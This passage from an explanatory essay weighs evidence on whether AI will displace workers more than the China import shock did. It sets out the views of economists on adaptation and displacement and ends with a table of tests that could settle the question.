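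AI exposure is also spread more evenly across local areas. The ten areas most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, compared with 1.2 times for the ten areas most exposed to AI. When one town loses its factories, local shops lose customers too, and the Federal Reserve can't cut interest rates for that town alone, as it can for the whole country when job losses are national.

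The argument about places is the stronger of the two. If losses are spread across regions, workers can't move to an unaffected one, but few did so anyway. The argument about education depends on graduates having other jobs to move to. Well-paid factory workers escaped the import shock by moving to firms it had not reached, but AI may reach many graduate jobs at once. New graduates already seem to be struggling. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, according to SIEPR, though AI is only one possible cause.

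The Economic Innovation Group concedes that AI could be worse than the import shock if it quickly displaced most of the 27 percent. It doubts this will happen, because data centres take years to build and computing equipment is already becoming more expensive. Strain, however, thinks workers are generally slow to change industry or region, and that this lesson applies to AI.

### The case that adaptation will hold

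The Carnegie Endowment traces the dispute over AI and jobs to disagreement about when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how many new jobs will appear. The people it calls "alarmed," including Amodei and Korinek, expect reliable AI within five to ten years and weak job creation. Those it calls "patient," including Acemoglu, expect reliable AI to take longer because AI still fails on unusual cases and organizations change slowly.

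Berger's best evidence for adaptation comes from software development. AI has changed that work more than almost any other, yet developers' share of US employment rose over the past year. But one year is a short test, and AI may change work faster than earlier technologies did. Levy Yeyati notes that workplaces have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who studied young workers in jobs exposed to AI, says "I don't think it's going to be decades this time" in the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*.

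Berger also thinks people who predict both rapid growth and mass unemployment neglect demand, because they rarely explain what the extra output would be for. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates how much demand matters in a job market of 300 people and 25 firms, where AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. In the simulation, AI raised unemployment by 23.7 percentage points when firms could not add positions and by 4.1 points when they could.

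The second figure depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Unemployment rose by only 0.7 points with a demand elasticity of 4, but by 7.2 points with an elasticity of 1.5. Estimates for whole industries are close to 1, lower than any value Fofanah tested. The simulation also keeps wages fixed and uses invented firms, so it shows why demand matters but doesn't predict unemployment.

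New work is the hardest part of the case to check in advance. *Expect an AI Shock to Change the Job Market, Not Destroy It* (Pethokoukis, 2025) cites Walmart, whose automated cold warehouses can ship more than twice as much as ordinary ones. Walmart executives expected total payroll to stay about the same, with new jobs in online sales. Their forecast leaves out any jobs that rivals lose to Walmart. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs making up for all the losses.

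### What would change each side's mind

| Evidence | Against those who expect adaptation | Against those who expect mass displacement |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose exposed jobs | Far more than 8% leave the labour force, outside a recession | Most find similar pay within a year, even as more people lose jobs |
| Jobs that AI barely affects | Pay falls as displaced workers crowd in | Employers hire the newcomers without cutting pay |
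| Software development | Output grows while employment falls at every age | Employment holds up, including among the young, as AI writes most code |
| Timing | Many occupations shrink within the same two or three years | Unemployment is still near 4% in May 2030 |

The last date is the end of the five-year period in Amodei's May 2025 warning about unemployment. A forecast of change over decades is harder to refute because its supporters can always wait longer, so the first three rows are fairer tests of that forecast.

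Testing the first row requires records that follow individual people. In areas exposed to Chinese imports, the number of jobs recovered within about a decade, but that total didn't show the factory workers who never recovered.
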